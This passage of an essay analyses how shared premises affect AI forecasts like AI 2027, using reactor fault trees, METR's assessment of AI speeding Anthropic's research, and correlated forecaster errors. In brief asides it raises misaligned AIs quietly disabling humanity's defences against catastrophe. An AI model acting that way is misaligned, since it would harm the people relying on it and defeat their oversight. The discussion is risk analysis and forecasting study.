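Shared causes made Browns Ferry more dangerous, but in the five-claim example they made the whole scenario 18 times as likely to come true. The effects differ because the two systems need different things to succeed.

A series system works only if every part works, like an old string of Christmas lights that goes dark if one bulb fails. A redundant system works as long as at least one part does, like the three pumps. If each part's probability of failure stays the same, a shared cause makes the parts fail together more often. This makes a series system more reliable, because one failure is enough to stop it and concentrating the failures in fewer cases leaves more cases with none. It makes a redundant system less reliable, because all the backups are more likely to fail at once.

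| What has to happen | Five independent claims | Five claims sharing the keystone |
|---|---|---|
| All five come true (series) | 1.3% | 24% |
| At least three come true | 35% | 40% |
| At least one comes true (redundant) | 93% | 65% |

The middle row changes little, so a reader who only wants to know whether most of a scenario will come true can ignore the keystone without much error. The keystone has the greatest effect at the extremes.

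The same contrast holds for pumps. If a plant needed all three pumps, independent failures would stop it 2.97% of the time. If a tenth of those failures had a shared cause, the figure would fall slightly to 2.77%, but losing all three pumps would become a thousand times as likely. Engineers worry about common causes mainly because safety systems have many backups.

A scenario forecast comes true in full only if every claim in it does, so it is a series system. Forecasts meant to check one another, and hedges against being wrong, are more like redundant systems, and a shared premise can make all of them fail in the same future. This difference also explains why shared causes have opposite effects in two of the arguments about AI risk. Soares's requirements for survival form a series system, so their shared dependence on humanity's competence makes survival more likely than if they were independent.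 Bentham's Bulldog's five ways of avoiding disaster are backups, so a shared cause would make disaster more likely.

Buterin got his factor of 18 by multiplying the separate effects of several defences against disease. If Kokotajlo is right in his reply that people would be relying on misaligned AIs, misalignment could disable all these defences at once, as the fire disabled the cooling systems. Air filters would help less if AIs ran them, but a filter that worked without any AI would not be vulnerable in this way, so Buterin's case is strongest for the simplest defences.

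Forecasters who want their whole story to come true need all five claims to hold, so for them the claims form a series system. For someone who fears the story's ending and thinks it requires all five, the same claims form a redundant system, because the failure of any one would prevent that ending. Both should use the same 24% chance that all five hold. A shared keystone raises that chance, which makes the forecasters more likely to be right and the feared ending more likely to happen.

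A shared premise doesn't by itself make a scenario more believable. The comparison holds each claim's marginal probability fixed, but discovering that the claims depend on a doubtful premise is often a reason to lower those probabilities. If a reader had given each claim 90% without noticing the keystone, discovering it should cut their estimate for the full scenario from 59% to 24%.

### Where the engineering analogy fails

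Engineers can estimate β because plants have many pumps and keep records of their failures. Even so, NRC staff have warned that uncertainties in common-cause models can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures as well as underestimate them. AI scenarios have no comparable record. The years from 2025 to 2030 happen only once, so nobody can count how often slow progress in automated research makes the rest of the scenario fail, and the 40%, 90% and 10% would all have to come from judgement.

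Lewis and colleagues, who faced a milder version of this problem, recommended against calculating absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought that fault trees could still reveal how accidents might unfold. Likewise, a reader of AI 2027 can work out which premises would each undermine most of the story if false, without knowing whether the chance that one of them is false is 40% or 70%. The list of cut sets deserves more trust than the final number. An unwelcome number is also a poor reason to abandon the method. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success that the agency did little quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

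The list itself may be incomplete. Lewis and colleagues wrote that no fault tree can be mathematically complete, and that analysts can only try to show that what they left out is small. They thought the main sources of common-cause failure in reactors were known, and named eight, including fires, earthquakes, floods and human error. It's harder to make such a list for an AI scenario. A war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or a collapse in investment would delay many of the events in AI 2027 at once, but there may be other common causes that nobody has thought of.

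People also respond to failures in ways that are hard to put in a fault tree. The staff at Browns Ferry found water where they could and repaired what they needed. If automated researchers ran short of chips, AI companies would adapt too, by buying more chips, looking for methods that need fewer experiments, or selling what they had. A failed premise might therefore damage a scenario less than its fault tree suggests, although later events would no longer match the forecast.

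The usual fault tree also assumes that each component either works or fails, but a premise about AI can be half true. Automated research, for example, might speed up progress several times over but never fifty times. Suppose the keystone has three possible states. It has a 25% chance of being fully true, which gives each claim a 90% chance; a 30% chance of being half true, which gives each a 50% chance; and a 45% chance of being false, which gives each a 10% chance. The marginal probability of each claim is still 42%. Adding the half-true state lowers the chance that all five come true from 24% to 16% and the chance that all five fail from 35% to 28%, while the chance that two or three come true rises from 8% to 24%. Complete success is still twelve times as likely as it would be if the claims were independent.

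A premise can also be true but late. In a reactor accident, a pump that starts too late is as bad as one that never starts, but a forecast with a late premise can still be partly right. If AIs that master coding take two years longer than expected to master the rest of research, every later date in AI 2027 is wrong, but much of the story could still happen. A fault tree would count this as a near-total failure if its claims were dated, and might count it as a success if they weren't. Forecasters can avoid this ambiguity by stating both the event and the date, and scoring them separately. It should also be possible to recognise a late premise from the results, because the claims that depend on it will tend to be late together, whereas unrelated errors would make some claims early and others late.

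## Have AI 2027's predictions moved together so far?

AI 2027 is now 20 months old, which is long enough to start checking whether its claims run late or early together. The record is still thin because none of the nine events in the earlier table is due yet. The earliest, the theft of Agent-2, is set for February 2027. For now, readers can check the scenario's numbers for its first months and follow how the authors have changed their dates.

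### The grades for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave each of AI 2027's measurable predictions for 2025 a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. For instance, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, after six months, so the multiplier is roughly a third.

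| Quantity | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Computing power | Fast growth | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind pace |

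Averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58–66%, depending on the method, which Lifland and Kokotajlo rounded to about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered the averages over individual predictions a worse guide. In July they raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

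The grades vary too much for the 65% figure to mean that everything ran about a third slow, as one would expect if a single late premise were holding it all back. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario while valuation fell far behind, though both measure the success of the same company. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 in the scenario. Computing power mostly kept pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. They were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

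Some of the scatter comes from mistakes in the predictions' starting points. The graph of time horizons published with AI 2027 contained an error, and horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace of that curve but 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the underlying model. AI's speed-up of software research fell behind the prediction mainly because the team later lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the story.

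In the five-claim example, a mixed result of two or three true claims was about seven times as likely if the claims were independent as if they shared the keystone. A mixed record is therefore evidence against a shared keystone, but only if the claims would depend on it, and most of the 2025 predictions don't. OpenAI could have reached $18 billion in revenue even if AI were never going to be much use in AI research. In the scenario, automated research starts to matter only in early 2026. The 2025 grades are therefore mainly a test of AI 2027's trend lines and provide very little evidence about its keystones.

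Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The scenario had described agents that could order a burrito but would struggle to find many users. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. Coding agents began to change programmers' work, though not especially through Slack or Teams, where the scenario had placed them. Lifland and Kokotajlo's qualitative grades deserve less weight than their numerical ones, because they were marking their own work and descriptions are easier to grade generously than numbers.

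The authors also used the 65% pace to make a forecast. If the rest of the scenario unfolded at that pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation depends on everything moving at the same pace, and the spread in the 2025 grades is a reason to doubt that it does.

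### Dates that moved back and then forward

By the time of the grading, the group had already pushed back its date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, in its December 2025 model. The dates then started moving earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cited METR's improved version of its time-horizon test, results from newer models, and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 and Lifland cut to 4.5. The group was also impressed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, after the group added other ways of forecasting Automated Coder.

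| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the two forecasters' medians for a later milestone, an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier. But the group's model forecasts every milestone from effective compute, so this shows only that the group's beliefs depend on one another. If research turned out to be much harder to automate than coding, the gap between the coding milestone and the later ones would be longer than forecast, even though the forecasts moved together in April.

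The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AIs able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

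The assumption about a slowdown will affect how this forecast is graded. The group is urging companies to pause, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If the companies slow down, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

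### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change was a study of Anthropic by METR. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

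The main public measure was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

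The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Reasonable alternatives gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its progress, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. Internal models' scores make that reading much harder to defend.

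Faster progress supports AI 2027's premise only if AI is causing it. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

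Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions included the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the full version. Some public evidence supports the doubling, but readers have to take the 80% figure on trust.

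The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained through large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models began a similar speedup only in late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, at a different time, and the pace of the industry's best models did not double twice, so perhaps Anthropic just benefited from the new training method later.

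This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it would help explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It is a weaker answer to METR's claim that AI is now the main reason Anthropic is still moving at the faster pace. The people who have seen the redacted evidence believe that claim, which is a reason to give it weight, though they called their judgement substantially uncertain.

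METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, examined the company's own assessment of the danger. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold in its safety policy for progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, where AI is a plausible cause.

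### A speed-up the model had almost ruled out

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change in multiplicative terms, AI alone is speeding progress up by 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Lifland and colleagues drew this figure from METR's estimates and calculated that it puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. In February, the same kind of speed-up was one of the measures running behind the scenario.

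The result had also looked very unlikely under the AI Futures Model. Less than three months earlier, the model's probability that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group's. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since people inside the companies had been warning of fast progress, and six weeks earlier, in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

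How surprising the result is depends on using the middle of METR's range. If overall progress were 1.3 times as fast and AI still accounted for 80% of the change, the AI-driven speed-up would be only about 1.2 times, as Greenblatt had expected. If overall progress were 3 times as fast, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 2.4 times.

Lifland and colleagues used the new figure to filter their model's simulated futures. In those where AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because futures that reach 1.7 by November usually climb even more steeply than that. Several simpler methods, which extend recent trends and mostly leave out further acceleration, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

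Filtering works like the five-claim example, where one success made the next more likely. But filtering on a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance leaves only its more extreme futures, which are a good guide only if the model is accurate at the extremes. A large surprise can also mean that the model is wrong. The group considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

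METR's estimate most directly contradicts the assumption that AIs would give little help with research before they could do all the coding. The forecasters pushed their dates back by years when they adopted that assumption in December 2025, and moved them earlier when the evidence went against it. Judged by these shifts, it has been one of the most important premises in the forecast, although few critics of AI 2027 had singled it out.

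### One report and two premises

AI 2027's forecast depends on AIs automating AI research soon and on each improvement then speeding up the next. The first could easily happen without the second. Companies might automate research in 2027, but progress might then settle at a few times today's pace because they don't have enough chips.

Cotra's reasoning links METR's result to how much work AIs are doing. An AI's capability depends on training compute and better methods. If growth in compute hasn't changed and overall progress has doubled, methods must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Developing better methods takes researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises Cotra's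 guess for today to a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The match is encouraging, but it depends on labour and chips mattering equally. With a labour exponent of 0.2, which is within the range in Kwa's model, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take nearly 100 times as much labour. Someone who thinks chips matter that much has to conclude that AI is helping Anthropic's staff far more than they realise, or that something else caused much of the speed-up.

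Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, split the feedback loop into three links and asked what METR had shown about each.

| Link in the loop | What METR's result suggests | Davidson's change of view |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Labour rose a lot during only about two years' worth of progress | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour increases total research effort | Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute | Slightly stronger |
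| More effort makes AI more capable | Some of the speed-up probably came from progress getting easier | A bit stronger |

Davidson thinks the evidence for shorter timelines is strong, because AI is already speeding up research more than he had expected and improving faster than he had expected. He became only moderately more confident in an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of chips. METR's result counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that more labour hardly helps unless the supply of chips also grows faster. It doesn't test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

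He also worries that many of the best new methods work only at larger scales of training, in which case AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might run out of useful things to discover. METR saw no serious bottleneck ahead, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic had redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. In an earlier version of the essay, posted on 12 November, Davidson wrote that the doubling ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme view. He ended by saying that things could still go either way and that he was less bullish than the AI Futures Project seemed to be.

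Davidson also argues that people who doubt AI's role cannot entirely dismiss the result. If AI added little labour, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, unless Anthropic's hiring or its supply of chips for experiments had also sped up. Getting more progress from the same effort would strengthen the last link in the loop.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a 30% chance to each of two independent premises: that AI now adds far more research labour than people thought, and that research effort produces far more progress than they thought. Suppose also that a speed-up like Anthropic's would appear 60% of the time if at least one premise were true, and 5% of the time if neither were. Seeing the speed-up raises the probability of each premise from 30% to 54%. If the forecaster then learned that AI had added little labour, the probability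 of the second premise would rise to 84%. If they learned that AI had added a lot, it would fall back to 30%, because the added labour would already explain the speed-up.

The two premises were independent until the forecaster saw evidence that either could explain. After that, doubting one is a reason to believe the other. This helps explain why the same report could change several parts of the AI 2027 forecast at once, and why it would be a mistake to raise each of them as if the others had not changed. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, the speed-up mostly strengthens the premise about effort, and perhaps only a little, because a company can introduce a new training method only once.

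### What one scenario can show

AI 2027's predictions about AI coding and research agents have moved together most clearly. In 2026, time horizons, Claude Code's revenue, the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff and the company's internal benchmark scores all rose quickly. These increases probably share a cause, which is some evidence for AI 2027's premise that skill at coding carries over into research. However, most of these numbers come from Anthropic, and several could be too high for the same reason, such as staff enthusiasm for their own product.

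In AI 2027, computing power and methods both improve rapidly. But according to METR, Anthropic doubled its pace of progress on benchmarks through better methods alone, while growth in training compute did not speed up. So AI's help with research does not seem to depend closely on faster growth in compute, at least at this level. We can also learn very little about the scenario's other premises from evidence about pace. Another doubling would not show whether Anthropic's AIs are misaligned, whether China and the US will race, or whether people could defend themselves.

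One scenario is not enough to show how strongly its claims depend on one another. Even the partial results can change quickly. AI's speed-up of research went from behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months. A better test will come if companies build a Superhuman AI Researcher and don't deliberately slow down. In AI 2027, superintelligence follows four months later. If it instead takes several years because experiments need more chips, the premise about automating research will have been right but the premise about runaway improvement wrong, and much of the story after August 2027 will be wrong as a result.

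## Do forecasts that agree confirm one another?

AI 2027 is only one scenario, so readers deciding whether to believe it will probably check other forecasts. Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and statistical models have all moved towards earlier dates for advanced AI. But forecasters who read the same evidence and share the same premises will often agree even when they are wrong.

### How many forecasters is a crowd worth?

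Suppose ten people estimate how long a drive will take, and each is typically off by 10 minutes for reasons of their own. Their errors partly cancel, so the average is typically off by only about 3 minutes. Now suppose they all used the same map, which is typically off by another 10 minutes. The average keeps all of the map's error, so it is typically off by about 10.5 minutes, and asking a thousand more people who use that map can't bring the typical error below 10 minutes.

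Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent sources a group like this is worth. In the simplest case, *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they move in lockstep. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the variance of the average is

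σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent forecasters has a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In the driving example, *r* is 0.5 because the map causes half the variance of each person's error. Ten people are therefore worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1 / *r*, which is 2 here, so no number of people with that map is worth more than 2 independent ones.

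| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

High correlations between forecasters seem to be common. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, the psychologists Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* predicted how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make them equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. However, the *Time* figure is the correlation between estimates, while the formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters uses the correlation between errors. Good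 forecasters' estimates should agree to some extent because they all track the truth, so the 13 staff may have been equivalent to more than 1.6.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he gives as usual for people in a crowd. The three models, from three rival companies, were therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since when an event with a 10% chance happens, every good forecaster will have rated it unlikely. Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had started to copy the models' errors after ChatGPT came out. He found none, but his test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

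Adding a less accurate forecaster to a group can improve its average more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose two forecasters are each typically off by 10 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. If a third just like them joins, the group's average is typically off by 9.3 years. If the third is instead typically off by 14 years, but with errors unrelated to theirs, the average is typically off by 7.9 years. Broomell and Budescu credit this principle to a 1978 paper by Hogarth. But a low correlation isn't always a good sign, because careless guessing also lowers it.

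A person can even gain a little accuracy by averaging several estimates of their own. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that this helps less than averaging different people's estimates, but helps more if the person reconsiders the question from a different premise. For example, someone who estimated a date for superintelligence by assuming that AI research speeds up enormously could estimate it again, assuming that it doesn't.

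### When to push an average towards 0 or 1

When forecasts are probabilities, what forecasters share also affects how confident the group should be. Suppose an event has a base rate of 50%, and two forecasters each say 80%. If both rely on the same article, the group's answer should be 80%. If each has a separate piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, the two pieces together multiply the odds by 16, and the group's answer should be about 94%, even though the average of the two forecasts is still 80%.

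Extremizing means moving an average forecast away from the middle. This helps when forecasters hold different evidence, because each is cautious without knowing what the others know, but it does harm when they share the same evidence, because it counts that evidence more than once.

The usual rule of moving an average forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two forecasters with separate evidence each say 30%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by about 3.9, so the two together imply a probability of about 62%. The rule would make the 30% average worse by moving it towards 0.

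People forecasting long-range AI questions probably each have little evidence that the others lack. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) compared simple averaging with a method that gives more weight to forecasters who seem to know something the others don't. The weighted method did about 21% better on questions whose answers were becoming clear, but only about 2% better on questions that were still very uncertain, where few people could know much that others didn't. Simple averages stopped improving at around 30 forecasters.

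In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They had read the same METR assessment of Anthropic and worked with the same model, so their agreement doesn't justify a higher probability than any of them gave.

### The 2016 election

Shared errors explain most of the disagreement between forecasters of the 2016 US presidential election. According to Appalachian State University's notes on Nate Silver, the final forecast from his site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 3 in 10 chance, while others gave him 1 in 100. Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* reports that the site's own model gave him about 12%.

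The forecasters had nearly the same polls. Sam Wang wrote in a post-mortem for the Princeton Election Consortium, one of the groups most confident that Hillary Clinton would win, that his group and FiveThirtyEight had very similar estimates of her lead. They assumed different correlated errors, the amount by which polls everywhere might be wrong in the same direction. Wang set his below one percentage point, whereas FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. He had chosen his figure in July, when it "seemed like a minor parameter".

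Suppose a candidate trails by 2 points in the states that will decide the election, and polling errors follow a bell curve. If the polls are typically off together by 0.8 points, the candidate has about a 0.6% chance of winning. If they are typically off together by 4 points, the chance is about 31%. These figures are invented, but the two chances are close to the odds that forecasters published.

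In 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which many people had thought safe for Clinton. On the morning of the election, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, FiveThirtyEight gave him a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. If the states had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been 0.8%. If they had been as closely dependent as possible, it would have been 16.5%, about twenty times higher. FiveThirtyEight simulated errors that affected the whole country, a region or a group of voters, such as a surge of support for Trump among white evangelicals, so when Clinton did badly in one Midwestern state in a simulation, she often did badly in its neighbours too.

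Trump beat his national polls by only 1 to 2 points, and his polls in the average swing state by 2 to 3. The polls were about as accurate as their average since 1968. One election can't show that 30% was the right probability, but an ordinary polling error was enough to produce a Trump victory that other forecasts had treated as almost impossible.

Counting correct state calls would not have exposed the problem. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* found that Wang called 46 states correctly and FiveThirtyEight 45. The forecasters' agreement did not help either. Almost all of them had Clinton ahead, but they were all relying on the same polls.

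### Are RAND's methods independent?

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI forecasting for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. In their key findings, they describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "independent" approaches that have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and say this consistency "strengthens the signal". The table gives the dates they report.

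| Method | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares AI training with the brain's computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with updated trends) |

The dates still differ by up to 17 years, partly because the methods define AGI differently, so the forecasts agree only on the direction of change. Much of that change probably comes from the same evidence. According to Sarma and colleagues, surveys can capture how experts react to events such as the release of GPT-3, and prediction markets often move quickly after major new models. The forecasts based on computing power changed because training compute had grown and algorithms had improved faster than assumed in their inputs,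 and those improvements also made the new AIs impressive.

The methods also influence one another. Sarma and colleagues say that the compute models are shaping expectations across research, industry and government, so a surveyed researcher or a Metaculus user may be partly repeating one of those models' predictions. They treat corporate investment in AI as another signal, but admit that corporate forecasts and spending reinforce each other. They also cite an "independent" European assessment that reached similar dates, but it reviewed the same evidence and was published by RAND too.

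A halt in computing power progress would also undermine all the methods. RAND's review mostly assumes that investment and improvement will continue. If investors lost patience, the Metaculus forecast and the compute models would both look too early, and the surveys might too.

Sarma and colleagues recognise much of this. They advise against treating each forecast as an independent data point and warn that shared social networks and incentives can cause "correlated errors". Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review under human direction, and Sarma and colleagues say they watched for blind spots that the models might share. The body of the review therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in its key findings.

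Agreement between forecasts is weaker confirmation when they share evidence and premises, as some invented numbers show. Suppose three methods each give a date that is typically off by 6 years because of what they share, and by another 4 years because of the method's own quirks. The correlation between their errors is 36 / 52, or about 0.69, so averaging the three reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.3 independent methods would. One method alone is typically off by 7.2 years, and the average of all three by 6.4. If the three methods were independent, their average would typically be off by 4.2 years.

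The agreement is still some evidence, because each method has weaknesses that the others lack. Researchers' answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, they put the full automation of labour 69 years later than machines that beat people at every task. Markets handle distant questions badly because bets on them tie up money for decades, and Cotra's model depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which nobody knows well. When all three forecasts move the same way, a badly worded survey or a thin market is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

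A stronger check would use evidence that could easily have come out differently. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they were 19% slower. The trial exposed the mistake by timing a few developers. Asking a thousand more for their impressions would probably have produced more agreement on the wrong answer.

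### Three routes to Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project looked for a check of this kind when it updated its model in August 2026. Its forecast of Automated Coder had relied on time horizons, but nobody knew how long a horizon Automated Coder would require, and people disagreed strongly about whether each doubling is easier than the last. So the group added one method based on coding uplift and another based on revenue. To its surprise, all three methods gave similar dates, which it called somewhat encouraging.

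The agreement is good evidence against one worry, that the early date results only from a bad guess about whether doublings get easier. A forecast based on uplift depends far less on that guess, so it would probably have given a later date if the worry were right.

The agreement is much weaker evidence for premises that the three methods share. Each method estimates how much effective compute Automated Coder will need, and the group then uses the same model to forecast when a company will have that much. If the supply of chips grows more slowly than expected, all three dates will be too early. Better AI models also tend to raise time horizons, coding uplift and revenue together, so one unusually good model from Anthropic could distort all three forecasts.

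The inputs overlap too. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 times and, seven months later, at 4 times, which implies that the gain over normal speed doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend on benchmarks, so the uplift estimate also depends partly on benchmark scores. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought progress was slower. Deferring to people he respects probably improved his estimate, but it also makes his agreement with Lifland weaker evidence.

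The forecasters still disagreed about how late Automated Coder might be. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030 if companies went as fast as they could. His colleague Brendan Halstead's equivalent date was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070. Similar answers from three methods did not settle how much to trust the model they all feed into.

### Almost everyone expected too little

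Most AI forecasts have also been wrong in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic. What they predicted would take six months usually took between six and 18.

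| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
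| Share of work tasks that AI assists | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most on both benchmarks, so most other forecasts were even further off. AI 2027 did comparatively well. Its timeline was somewhat too fast overall, but it forecast that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

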